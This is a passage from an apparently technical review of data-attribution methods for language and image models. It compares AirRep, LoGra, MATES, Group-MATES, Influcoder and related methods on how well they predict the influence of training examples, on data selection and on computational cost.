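Sun and colleagues computed the LDS on data not used to train AirRep: held-out FLAN examples, Alpaca (instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model), Tulu (a mixture of 12 sources) and SafeRLHF (questions with answers labeled safe or unsafe). The gradient baselines include LoGra, an influence-function method that compresses each layer's gradients, and DsDm, which is similar to TRAK. TF-IDF is a word-matching score similar to BM25, and DSIR uses counts of short word sequences. The table gives the LDS multiplied by 100.

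| Method | Numbers per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | – | 0.49 | 2.01 | −0.49 | −2.10 | −0.02 |
| Last-layer hidden states | 896 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| TF-IDF | – | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
| LoGra, small | 1,152 | 13.32 | 6.87 | 10.16 | 24.76 | 13.78 |
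| LESS | 8,196 | 16.40 | 9.59 | 13.02 | 25.63 | 16.16 |
| DsDm | 18,432 | 19.67 | 12.15 | 14.31 | 25.94 | 18.02 |
| LoGra, large | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

AirRep's lead over the larger version of LoGra is small on FLAN and Tulu and large on the other two datasets. AirRep had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of outcome that the LDS measures, while the gradient methods used no retraining results. But it also beat LoGra when the test subsets differed in size from those it had trained on, most clearly when they were larger. A correlation of 0.26 is still low, probably in part because chance differences between training runs limit how well any method can do.

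The two untrained similarity methods are close to useless on FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu, where even word matching does better. But on SafeRLHF, GTE-Small beats TracIn, LESS and DsDm and nearly ties with LoGra. Sun and colleagues don't explain this, but an answer's effect on other answers in SafeRLHF probably depends largely on its subject and on whether it is safe, and both are visible in the wording. TF-IDF does almost as well as GTE-Small there.

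In FLAN, the effect probably depends more on the task. Some tasks involve summarising news articles and others involve sorting them by topic, so an embedder may place two articles about the same event close together even though a model learns different skills from them. GTE-Small's nearest neighbour came from the query's own FLAN task only 51% of the time. That is far above chance for 66 tasks, but the LDS also depends on thousands of more distant examples. An embedder's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, where influence may depend on a property it wasn't trained to represent.

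Most of AirRep's improvement comes from retraining the embedder. Retraining with a plain average in place of the attention weights raised the mean score from 7.65 to 19.82, slightly above LoGra's. The attention weights added another 6.41 points. Adding such weights to GTE-Small or LoGra without training them made little difference.

The version with a plain average is close to a controlled experiment because it shares GTE-Small's architecture, 384 numbers per text and dot product, and differs mainly in what it was trained on. A short vector computed from the text alone can therefore hold more information about influence than the results of off-the-shelf embeddings suggest. Sun and colleagues argue that existing text representations do badly because nobody designed them for attribution. Dot products can also be negative, so the embeddings can represent harmful influence, and the retraining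 labels show which groups of examples did harm.

### Class labels and data selection

Sun and colleagues also ran a label-based test modelled on the identical class test. The table gives the percentage of queries whose top-ranked training example shared their task (FLAN), source (Tulu) or safety label (SafeRLHF).

| Method | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 50.59 | 76.60 | 90.60 |
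| LoGra, small | 71.61 | 76.60 | 78.00 |
| LoGra, large | 85.44 | 86.00 | 83.20 |
| AirRep | 86.41 | 88.20 | 87.20 |

AirRep learned to group examples by task without seeing any task labels. On SafeRLHF, however, the untrained embedder finds answers with the right safety label for slightly more queries, a difference of 17 out of 500. Sun and colleagues attribute this to AirRep's training data, which came from UltraChat and contains no harmful content. Yet AirRep is much better at predicting the effects of retraining on the same dataset, with an LDS of 46.08 against 26.80. A researcher who ran only the label-based test would have chosen the worse embedder for predicting influence.

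In a data-selection test, each method was used to choose 1,000 of 100,000 examples for every FLAN task, and models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were fine-tuned on the chosen examples. On average, models trained on AirRep's selections did about as well as those trained on the gradient methods' selections or the full dataset, and better than those trained on GTE-Small's selections.

The extra training can raise scores. On PAWS, which tests whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, the smallest model scored 63 with GTE-Small's selection, 83 with AirRep's and 91 with LoGra's. Most tasks had only about 100 test questions, so single results are noisy. On MRPC, another paraphrase test, the largest model scored 50 with AirRep's selection and 70 with random data.

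### One embedder for many models

AirRep's labels all came from a model with half a billion parameters, but its scores also predicted retraining results for Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion, about as well as the best gradient methods. It also predicted retraining results for LLaMA-1B, a model from another family, better than LoGra did, even when LoGra used LLaMA-1B's own gradients.

This makes AirRep practical, because using it doesn't require fine-tuning a large model 10,000 times. But like any separate embedder, AirRep gives the same scores for every model. Its success suggests that much of the influence of fine-tuning data is common to similar models. In subliminal learning, however, the effect depended on a shared base model, so labels from a different model would probably be useless.

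### When does the training pay off?

Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as LoGra and needs about a fiftieth of the storage. Making the labels took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs and training the embedder took another five, or roughly 200 GPU-hours in total. Someone who can reuse the published model can skip both steps.

If AirRep has to be retrained for new data, Sun and colleagues put its break-even point with LoGra at about 475,000 examples, where each method needs 5.6 GPU-hours. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could process more than 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. These figures are for a version of AirRep that was trained on about 100,000 examples, 1% of the full amount, and only just outperforms the smaller version of LoGra. At LoGra's implied speed of about 83,000 examples per GPU-hour, AirRep with the full 200 GPU-hours of training would break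 even only after about 17 million examples.

It is hard to judge in advance whether new labels are needed. The SafeRLHF results show that AirRep can work on a kind of content missing from its training data, but can also lose some of what the original embedder represented. Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning, and did not retrain after deleting the top-ranked examples for individual queries.

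### Predicting influence during pre-training

MATES (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024), the selection method that did well in *DATE-LM*, also trains a small model to predict influence. It measures how much one training step on a document lowers the current model's loss on LAMBADA, and trains BERT to predict that reduction from the document's text. BERT gives each document one score for a fixed target, so MATES cannot trace a particular answer to training documents.

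The predictions also go out of date. A Wikipedia passage about American football ranked second among 80,000 documents after 20,000 training steps and about 23,000th after 30,000. A predictor refreshed every 10,000 steps reached a correlation of about 0.7 with the measured effects, while predictors trained only once stayed below 0.5. AirRep may transfer between models more easily because its labels reflect a complete fine-tuning run, whereas those of MATES reflect a single training step. With refreshed predictions, MATES raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on nine benchmarks from 46.4 to 47.5, and selection took 11.5% of the total computation.

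MATES assumes that documents contribute independently. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, found that choosing documents one by one soon diverges from choosing the best group, after only about a hundred documents. Their successor, Group-MATES, learns from the effects of training on pairs. If u_A and u_B are the predicted effects of documents A and B alone, the predicted joint effect is

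u_A + (1 − sim(A, B)) × u_B

before training adjusts two constants in the formula. Suppose that A and a near copy each lower the loss by 0.3, and that their vectors have a similarity of 0.83. The predicted joint effect is 0.3 + 0.17 × 0.3 = 0.35. Similarity between two training documents thus serves as a measure of redundancy.

On a benchmark of 22 tasks, Group-MATES scored 23.5 with a model of 412 million parameters, compared with 22.3 for MATES and 21.4 for random selection. With 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were 30.7, 30.3 and 29.5, so modelling pairs helped less.

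### Learning from a slower attribution method

An embedder can also learn from another method's scores, which avoids most of the retraining. The closest successor to AirRep is Influcoder (Kachler and colleagues, 2026), which computes Qwen3-4B's gradients for a sample of examples and trains a 68-million-parameter encoder to reproduce the cosine similarities between those gradients. With as few as 300 samples, the encoder matched Qwen3-4B's gradient rankings better than gradients from smaller Qwen3 models did. Including its training, Influcoder became more efficient than LESS on a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 7,100 examples, and more efficient than LoGra after 25,000.

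In the search for toxic conversations, this training raised the encoder's average precision from 0.54 to 0.65, nearly matching LESS. The whole job, including training, took about six minutes, compared with 80 for LESS. On the planted false facts from *DATE-LM*, Recall@50 rose from 0.28 to 0.46, above RepSim but below LESS.

Kachler and colleagues warn that Influcoder performs significantly worse on kinds of data it was not trained on. It also learns to imitate gradients, even where they measure influence incorrectly. If gradients give higher scores to examples that share the query's answer format, Influcoder probably will too.

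Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, ran the removal test that the work on text lacks. Their slow method makes an image generator unlearn one of its own pictures and checks which training images the generator then reproduces less well. They used these rankings to train a small network on top of standard image and text features. For each of 110 generated pictures, they deleted the top-ranked training images, retrained the generator from scratch and measured how much its loss on the picture rose. The table gives the rise in thousandths.

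| Images chosen by | 500 deleted | 1,000 deleted | 4,000 deleted | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 | – |
| Untrained features | 4.88 | 5.55 | 8.02 | 0.02 seconds |
| Trained features | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 | 0.02 seconds |
| Unlearning | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 | 2.3 hours |

Training closed about half of the gap between the untrained features and the unlearning method. With 500 deletions, the improvement could be due to chance, but it is clearer with 1,000 and 4,000. Because the network learned only from ranks, its scores don't show how much more one image mattered than another. A scheme to pay the creators of training images might need that information.

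The way Wang and colleagues collected the rankings also limits what the network can learn. To save time, they scored only the 10,000 training images, out of about 100,000, whose visual features were closest to each picture's. They drew a tenth of the network's training examples from the remaining images and gave these the lowest rank without checking their influence. This trains the network to rank an image last if it affected the generator's output without resembling it.
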